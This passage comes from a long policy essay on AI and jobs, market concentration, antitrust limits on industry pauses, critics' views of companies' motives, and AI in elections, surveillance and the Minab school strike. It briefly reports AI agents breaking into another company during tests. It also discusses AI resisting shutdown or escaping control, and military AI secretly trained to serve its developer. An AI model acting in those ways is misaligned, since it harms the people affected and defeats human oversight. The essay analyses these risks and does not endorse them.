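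The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) that uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment in the more and less exposed groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

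Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The researchers first reported the pattern in August 2025, and the same measure gave 15% in the data from July of that year.

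This gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they use it to help with tasks, employment is flat or rising, particularly among older workers.

In October 2025 researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale seemed to find the opposite when they examined how the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they report that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. The occupational mix was changing slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, but the change had begun before ChatGPT.

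These two findings are easy to reconcile because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall among those workers is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. The Yale researchers say their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a house burning down. The Stanford team agrees that there is no disruption on that larger scale. Total employment in its sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The most recent year looks a little worse, since Richardson of ADP Research reports that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to June.

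A newer study is harder to reconcile with Stanford's. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026. They look at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who have left education, and compare each summer with earlier summers because graduates always struggle most in June, July and August. Unemployment did not spike in 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Also counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase.

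Part of the answer may be that young people are finding work outside the fields they trained for. In the Stanford data, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, because growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the loss. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in a study of unemployment.

But the Stanford figure also depends a good deal on what the researchers adjust for. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018.

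| Adjusted for | Relative change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
| Working from home | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0%, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education halves the estimated effect. If the pandemic damaged students' education, employers might have become warier of new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and −9.1% would be the fairer estimate. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment could also remove some of AI's real effect.

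The sample matters even more. Between 2022 and 2024, ADP's payroll records show a relative fall of 13.2%, while a large national survey shows 2.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and leaves out new ones, so the national effect may be much smaller than the headline figure. The exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT. That can't fully explain the decline, which continued for more than three years after these jobs had returned to their earlier level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

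To settle the matter, researchers would need records from all employers that show workers' ages and occupations and follow the same people over time. Those records would show whether the missing young programmers are in worse jobs, in small firms that ADP doesn't cover, or still studying.

The effect on wages is even less clear. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. They find a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The Stanford team finds nearly the reverse, with an effect on jobs and hardly any on base pay. But its pay data leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, and workers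 in exposed jobs who stayed at the same firm did get smaller real pay rises. Apollo finds the largest effect, 24.3%, among service workers. It would be surprising if AI hurt their pay the most, which makes it more likely that something else is also holding it down.

If the Stanford pattern is right, most of the proposed remedies would miss the people affected, who are never hired in the first place. Layoff notices cover only people who already had jobs. Unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, and unions mainly bargain for current workers. Warner's tax incentives would encourage companies to train existing employees. The reporting bill in Congress might do better, because Sara Jacobs, one of its House sponsors, says it would also track shifts in hiring.

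### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures what AI could do if given the work, while employment figures describe what employers have done so far. The index uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's.

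The best score rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, when two other leading models scored about 21%. With improvement this fast, it is unwise to assume that the job market of early 2026 will last. The Stanford data end in June and Fairlie and Wu's in August, so neither can show how employers will use the November models.

A 41.3% pass rate on projects does not mean that 41.3% of jobs can be automated, because a job combines many tasks, and some of them, such as finding out what a client really wants, come before there is any brief to hand over. Somebody also has to check the agent's work, since it fails on about six projects in ten. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the client saves little. Cheaper work can also increase demand. A business that could never afford an animated advert might now commission one and hire a person to oversee it.

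The employment evidence also mostly leaves out freelancers. ADP's sample covers full-time employees, and layoff notices don't cover people whose clients stop hiring them. AI could take a large share of freelance work before the loss appeared in payroll figures.

### Which danger should come first

Labour advocates have three good reasons to want regulators to give jobs a higher priority. Job losses are a nearer threat than runaway AI, they are likely to affect more people in any given year, and the law already has tools for dealing with them. Regulators have decades of experience with layoff notices, unemployment benefits and collective bargaining, but none with an AI system that resists shutdown.

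Some labour advocates worry that even AI at work gets too much attention. In 2024 Celine McNicholas of the Economic Policy Institute warned that employers would benefit if policymakers concentrated on AI and neglected older reforms that give workers more power. This is also a distraction argument, but the alleged distraction is AI policy in general, including policy meant to protect workers.

People who fear runaway AI can reply that the same rise in capability drives both job losses and the risk of losing control. An agent that can complete a freelancer's project unsupervised is also closer to being able to run a long cyberattack or do AI research that way. On this view, evidence of fast automation makes both problems more urgent, and a government that believes the warnings about jobs can't consistently dismiss the warnings about control.

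The risk of job loss is only partly connected to the risk of runaway AI. Fast automation is evidence that AI systems are becoming capable enough to be dangerous, but not much evidence about whether they would pursue goals of their own or whether people could correct them. An AI that was obedient and easy to switch off could still put millions of people out of work. Much of what unions object to, such as surveillance and automated firing, would also remain if AI never improved again.

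The two sides are closer in practice than in their slogans. In spring 2026 a group of unions, civil rights organisations and think tanks asked Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, also signed, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Unions have also moved closer to those worried about runaway AI. In September Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that warnings of rogue AI were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*.

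Sanders presses both concerns harder than anyone else in Congress. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could bring 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass. In a Senate speech in early December, covered in Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Sanders spoke about job security, privacy and democracy, but his greatest fear was that AI could "escape human control". He admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

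### The objection that both sides believe the hype

Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks Sanders is wrong on both counts. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, published by the Law and Political Economy Project, he argues that people who predict mass unemployment and people who predict extinction have both accepted the industry's forecast of imminent transformation. Sanders's staff, for example, warned that AI could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, a number they got by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions.

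Scherer thinks the forecasts do harm because companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and more intensive work. If so, advocates who repeat the forecasts to win support for workers may be weakening those workers' bargaining position.

Scherer thinks the larger danger is financial. Big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and they are borrowing a growing share of it. Many of the loans on data centres come due within a few years. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500. A crash would eliminate jobs throughout the economy, including at firms that had never used AI.

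Scherer's case against the technology has become less convincing. It relies on a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, and on the claim that language models can't overcome their errors. If they can't, the jump in the Remote Labor Index is hard to explain. But the financial argument doesn't depend on AI being useless. As Scherer points out, the loans could fail if AI transforms the economy more slowly than investors expect.

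### Whether a slowdown would help workers

Slowing AI progress seems to address both of Sanders's concerns, since AI that improves more slowly should also replace people more slowly. But workers might not benefit.

A pause on training new models would not stop employers from using the ones they have. The gap in young people's employment opened when employers were using models that are now out of date, and companies have only begun to redesign their work around AI. If slow adoption is what currently protects most jobs, a pause would do little for workers in the first few years. Its benefit would come later, when employers would otherwise have had more capable models.

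Delay is also useful only if it gives people time to adjust. Suppose AI displaced 10% of US jobs within a decade. That would be roughly 16 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year. If the same change took twenty years, it would be 800,000 a year, and employers could manage more of it by not replacing people who retire. But leaving those jobs unfilled is hardest on people looking for their first job, who already seem to be losing out. During the extra years, they would need new training or new kinds of entry-level work.

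Some workers would lose from a slowdown. The workers AI helps in their jobs tend to be older and more experienced, and they would wait longer for that benefit. If a slowdown stopped data-centre construction, building workers would lose their jobs almost at once.

If Scherer is right that a crash becomes likely when AI develops more slowly than investors expect, a law that slows AI to protect jobs could trigger a crash and put workers through a recession. But if the bubble is going to burst anyway, it will probably do more damage the longer companies keep borrowing, so an early slowdown might eliminate fewer jobs than a late crash. In either case, a government that wanted to slow AI for workers' sake would be wise to pass something like Wyden's longer unemployment benefits first.

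## Market power and the charge that warnings serve the companies

A slowdown would also change how AI companies compete, and many critics think there is too little competition already. Some suspect that company heads warn about runaway AI to keep it that way.

### Who controls the industry

An AI company needs chips, data centres and a model good enough to sell, and a few firms dominate each. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. In late 2025, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, the computing power that customers rent. The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

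Some of these firms also own stakes in others. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Google therefore gains when Anthropic does well, even though Anthropic competes with its Gemini models.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that the problem extends to older markets that the United States never properly regulated. Models learn from data from the web, social media and data brokers, and they reach people through search engines, browsers and app stores. The paper compares the lack of proper regulation to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which take more work to fix the longer others build on them.

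A concentrated market can still be competitive. The leading AI developers often overtake one another, open-weight models are only months behind, and customers can quickly try another chatbot. Changing cloud provider is much harder. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year, and that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British cloud market. The worry about market power is therefore better founded for chips and cloud computing than for AI models.

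Competition authorities have mostly focused on deals and distribution. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that the big cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic came with conditions, including that the developers spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. That September an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, as part of a case about its search monopoly, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to put Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under its strictest competition rules. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might order emergency measures to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI assistants. None of these steps broke up an AI company or concerned safety.

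### Concentration as a catastrophe

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) treats concentration as a possible catastrophe in its own right. Carvalho thinks people who worry about controlling AI overlook the question of who controls its controllers, and writes that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

In the essay's scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give AI companies their own legal regime. This helps the companies buy other businesses until they have absorbed much of the economy, including energy and logistics. Because AI matters for national security, the companies also merge into the security state. They could then cut off a disfavoured firm, or a whole country, from software it can't do without. Carvalho compares such a cutoff to a national strike, and thinks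 AI could concentrate power further than earlier technologies because it is an input to almost every kind of mental work and a company can sell it anywhere from one place.

Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be extremely bad. The case for acting on it is therefore much like the case for acting on runaway AI, and it has the same weakness, because nobody can measure the probability. A critic who dismisses extinction as speculative can't consistently rely on Carvalho's scenario. The scenario also depends on the leading companies keeping their lead, since no company can charge the whole world for access if others can catch up cheaply.

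### How safety rules could favour large firms

If complying with a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. A large company might be glad to pay that if the law drove smaller competitors out of business.

Exempting smaller firms changes the result. The table applies California's revenue threshold of $500 million to the same cost.

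| Yearly revenue | Share spent if everyone must comply | Share spent with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the threshold, no firm pays more than 1% of its revenue. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on $5 million of new costs for $2 million of new revenue, but few companies with a successful AI product would stop growing to avoid that.

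A compute threshold protects small firms less reliably, because it stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 28 million hours on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $56 million, and a $5 million compliance bill adds 9%. Once the price of computing has halved twice, the same run costs $14 million and compliance adds 36%. Europe's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. A run of that size costs under $6 million at $2 an hour, so the same compliance bill would nearly double the cost.

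Revenue thresholds that help competition can weaken safety, because the harm from an escaped model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A new laboratory may have billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue, and California would then excuse it from most duties even if its model were as dangerous as any other company's.

Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. That is some evidence that he doesn't want to crush start-ups with paperwork, but it is weaker than it looks, because start-ups far from the frontier don't threaten Anthropic. A frontier law would still cover the companies that could.

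### What a licence or a slowdown would do

Under a licensing system, a company bears the cost of waiting for approval as well as the cost of compliance. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell until a regulator approves its first model would spend $30 million during a three-month wait, six times the compliance bill above. A large company could keep selling last year's model in the meantime. The regulator could shorten the wait by hiring more staff or examining newcomers first, but licensing would still favour firms that already have products.

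David Sacks made this objection in August when he said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Fortune (2026) quotes him predicting long queues for testing and approval, and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. The magazine replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Drug companies are an example, although small ones often sell a promising medicine to a large company that can afford the trials. Licensing AI might similarly reduce the number of independent companies, even if plenty of inventors remained.

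If every serious developer joined an agreed slowdown, the leading companies would keep their lead and could spend less. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the rate at which Anthropic and OpenAI spend investors' money could be the real reason they want to slow down. But if some developers stayed out, the leaders would lose ground to them. A slowdown therefore protects the leading companies only if it also binds their competitors, and it improves safety only under the same condition. A company would make the same request whether it wanted safety or commercial advantage, so the request isn't evidence of its motive.

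### When competitors agree to slow down

American competition law makes an agreement between AI companies to pause development risky, whatever its purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means the court won't consider any justification for them. Companies that agree to stop developing and releasing products are, at least in form, limiting output.

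The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met a safety standard. Felstead compares three ways to run it:

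- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but it would also achieve little.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. A court might accept this, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with each other. This is the most dangerous version legally, since a court could treat it as a plain limit on output.

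To trust one another, the companies need firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating. A prosecutor would use these same measures to prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American competition law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the people at risk from a catastrophe mostly aren't their customers. But a company would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

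On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private companies control its safety through deals with each other.

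The case looks difficult to win. The plaintiffs have to show that an essay, and social media posts welcoming it, amounted to an agreement. To get damages, they also have to show that they lost something, which looks hard because Anthropic released a new flagship model two months later.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Officials of both the White House and Congress were hostile:

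- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.
- Senator Josh Hawley, who has written a bill on loss of control himself, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.
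- In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption they wanted as broad, not narrow.

The idea had more success earlier in the year. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill.

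The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of specialists in competition law whether companies need an exemption from it. The most common answer was that they do not, but would benefit from official guidance. The Justice Department can already tell a company in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One panellist warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not report how many panellists gave each answer, so the paper is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

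Much of the dispute would go away if people separated sharing information from agreeing to slow down. Competitors who warn each other about a dangerous test result aren't limiting anyone's output. Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect such warnings as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse but think safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure.

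For an actual slowdown, Felstead prefers a law that makes developers stop when a model crosses a set threshold. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. The law should also appeal to people who distrust the companies, because legislators would set the terms. Felstead admits that such a law is the least likely solution in the near term.

### Four claims about motive

Critics who say the warnings are self-serving make at least four different claims, and evidence against one often leaves the others standing.

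One version of the charge is that the warnings are hype, because describing a product as powerful enough to destroy humanity makes it sound worth buying. Timnit Gebru's complaint on Democracy Now! that faulty systems are sold as superintelligent is an example. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that it now seems to believe the myth itself. If so, the executives are exaggerating but believe what they say.

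It is reasonable to suspect that talk of superintelligence is hype, but hype explains the summer's disclosures less well. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent into its systems won't be reassured to learn that the maker's agents broke into another company. In August Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that people should make that criticism instead of complaining about marketing.

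Another charge is that the warnings are a distraction. The law scholar Paul Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls them "a misdirection play" and says the executives talk as if they were witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Attention to the risk of extinction does not seem to have reduced concern about present harms much, but a company could still have intended its warnings as a distraction.

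A more serious charge is that the companies want to escape liability. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026) says that they "launder responsibility" by talking about what their tools might do, even though people at the companies decided to build them. Her example is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. She is right that OpenAI was responsible for its tests, but that doesn't make the danger imaginary.

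The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes the charge more specific in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She lists what the industry has asked for: a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, a new federal agency to license large models, and immunity from competition law. Each would replace existing law with something companies find easier to control. Teachout would instead strengthen existing law by giving individuals more power to sue and spreading enforcement over many states, so that nobody can capture all of it at once. Critics of market power disagree about creating a new agency, since Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to establish an expert one.

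The warnings are a poor way to avoid liability, because a company that has publicly said its product could cause a disaster will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen one. Teachout's charge is more convincing when applied to the legal changes that companies request alongside the warnings. Licensing alone does not protect a company from lawsuits, but a clause that overrides state law might, and anyone can check whether a bill contains one.

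Teachout also expects financial markets to help, arguing that if a company must tell investors that its product might destroy civilisation, they won't invest and the company won't build it. Anthropic's share sale casts doubt on this. Nine days after the company announced in its filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they had little reason to price in the worst disasters. But the market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, so a court could make it pay for much of the damage from anything short of a catastrophe.

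Sacks agrees with Teachout on liability, although they are on opposite political sides. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, not an approval system, to discipline AI companies. Europe's new strict rules on product liability start on 9 December 2026. But Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", whereas Teachout wants the law to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

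The last claim is regulatory capture, and Gebru and Sacks use the term for nearly opposite things. Gebru accuses the companies of lobbying for "self-policing" so that they face only weak rules. Sacks and Ferguson accuse them of wanting strong rules that keep newcomers out. Both can happen, but the remedies conflict. Legislators should add outside inspectors and large fines if the rules are too weak, but doing so would make things worse if the rules are already too strong.

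### What Alexander's reply settles

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He argues, among other things, that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as those with one. He points out that of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, the two who warn of the danger have no ties to a major AI company. The third, Yann LeCun, runs one worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

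His other main argument is that company heads were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A 62-page record of the debate survives. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help to raise money and win.

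This is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, since he is unlikely to have invented a fear in 2013 to support a share sale in 2026. It also shows that he wanted developers to cooperate long before he had a market position to protect. The evidence is much thinner for the industry as a whole, and the Brockman story suggests that some executives cared more about winning.

Alexander also calls the supposed plots "incredibly dumb", and the September campaign did go badly as a way to get favours from the government. It led to a lawsuit and made both the FTC chairman and the White House suspicious of the companies' motives. But the companies may still have intended it to win favours.

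A sincere warning can still benefit the company that gives it. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard example of this effect in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors. A safety law could similarly protect Anthropic's market position even if Amodei had never considered that effect.

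People can also hold a convenient belief sincerely. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could conclude that nobody should build it, or that careful people should build it first. Only the second conclusion is compatible with running an AI company. The independent experts support the claim that the danger is real, but their agreement doesn't show that Anthropic should be the one to handle it or that its proposed rules are right.

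Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, takes this position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was about to tell investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf would not leave the industry to regulate itself.

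### People who fear AI and distrust Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The new statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also object that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

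Many of the signatories, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, think AI could escape human control, and they would be unlikely to join a plot to promote Anthropic. The statement therefore supports Alexander on one point, since people clearly can fear runaway AI without being loyal to the companies. It also supports Karpf, because people who share Amodei's fear don't trust his company to deal with it. Not every signatory shares that fear. Steven Pinker signed despite his doubts about AI doom, and so did some people who want AI to develop faster. The thousand signatories agree that Anthropic is unsafe, but they may not agree about what it should do.

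Anthropic again cites the prisoner's dilemma to answer the charge about pausing, arguing that if it stopped alone, a less careful company would take the lead. But if Anthropic won't pause alone, and competition law may forbid it from agreeing on a pause with competitors, only a government can make the pause happen.

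## Elections, concentrated power and who decides

A government strong enough to make AI companies pause could also abuse that strength, so the case for a pause depends partly on whether citizens can still control their government. Critics who put democracy first worry that AI weakens this control. Companies or campaigns could use AI to manipulate voters, and states could use it to watch citizens. A small group could use it to rule without other people's help, and armies could use it to kill without anyone being held responsible.

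### Persuading voters and watching citizens

The best evidence on manipulation comes from experiments. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a real election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for traditional political advertisements. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. The chatbots mostly persuaded people with factual claims and evidence, but some of the claims were false.

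The participants in the experiment had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. A campaign would have to get voters to do the same, and its opponents could run chatbots too, so the experiment doesn't show that AI has decided any election. The company behind a popular assistant wouldn't need to recruit anyone, because people already use it. Derek Levine, a commentator on US-China relations, points out in Asia Times that an assistant can give different people different answers to the same question. That would make a slight political lean much harder for outsiders to spot in an assistant than in a newspaper.

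Police surveillance in Xinjiang, in western China, is well documented. The police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from sources such as checkpoints, phones and cameras. According to a leaked bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training" camps.

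Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the police's app and found fairly simple rules, such as flagging people who used too much electricity. Officers still had to visit homes and type in answers. Mass surveillance was therefore possible without advanced AI, but it required a large police force. With better AI, a government would need fewer officers, so there would be fewer people who might refuse an order or leak a bulletin.

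### Ruling without other people's help

A small group that wants to take power usually needs a large one to cooperate. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince these people that the work is at least acceptable, but they wouldn't have to if enough capable AI could do the work instead.

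Hadshar describes three routes to extreme power, which could reinforce one another. A group might seize an institution, grow so rich that governments cater to it, or confuse people so badly that they can't organise against it. A coup could succeed if military AI obeyed the head of state instead of the law, if its developer had secretly trained it to be loyal to the company, or if somebody hacked it.

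Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, and the most instructive case involves no AI. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got in anyway, and within three hours they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, and its ruling partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

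An automated force might carry out unlawful orders without hesitation. But developers could train it to refuse them, and it might then protect the constitution better than a frightened conscript would. Much depends on who trains the system and who is allowed to check it.

### The school in Minab

AI's role in the worst recent military case is still disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in all and cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

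Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this, but its headline is overstated because AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon had published no finding. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

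Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that doubts about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting appeared within weeks. The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review. By 26 November the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings.

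The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but an officer who approves a recommendation without the time or staff to check it has decided little. That resembles passive loss of control. Nothing reported so far suggests that the software pursued a goal of its own. Without the Pentagon's findings, the public can't tell how much of the fault lay with the software, the old images or the people who used them.

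### Whether the danger is people or AI

In Xinjiang and Minab, people used AI against other people. Levine concludes in Asia Times that fear of losing control to a superintelligence is misplaced. He thinks the more serious risks are that a few companies and states will control information, and that people will lose a shared picture of reality. He opposes a slowdown and favors competition between AI systems, more transparency and better education.

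The case for this position is stronger than Levine makes it. Dictators have killed millions of people, and no AI has done anything comparable. Solving misalignment wouldn't help against dictators, because they would want an AI that reliably does what its owner wants.

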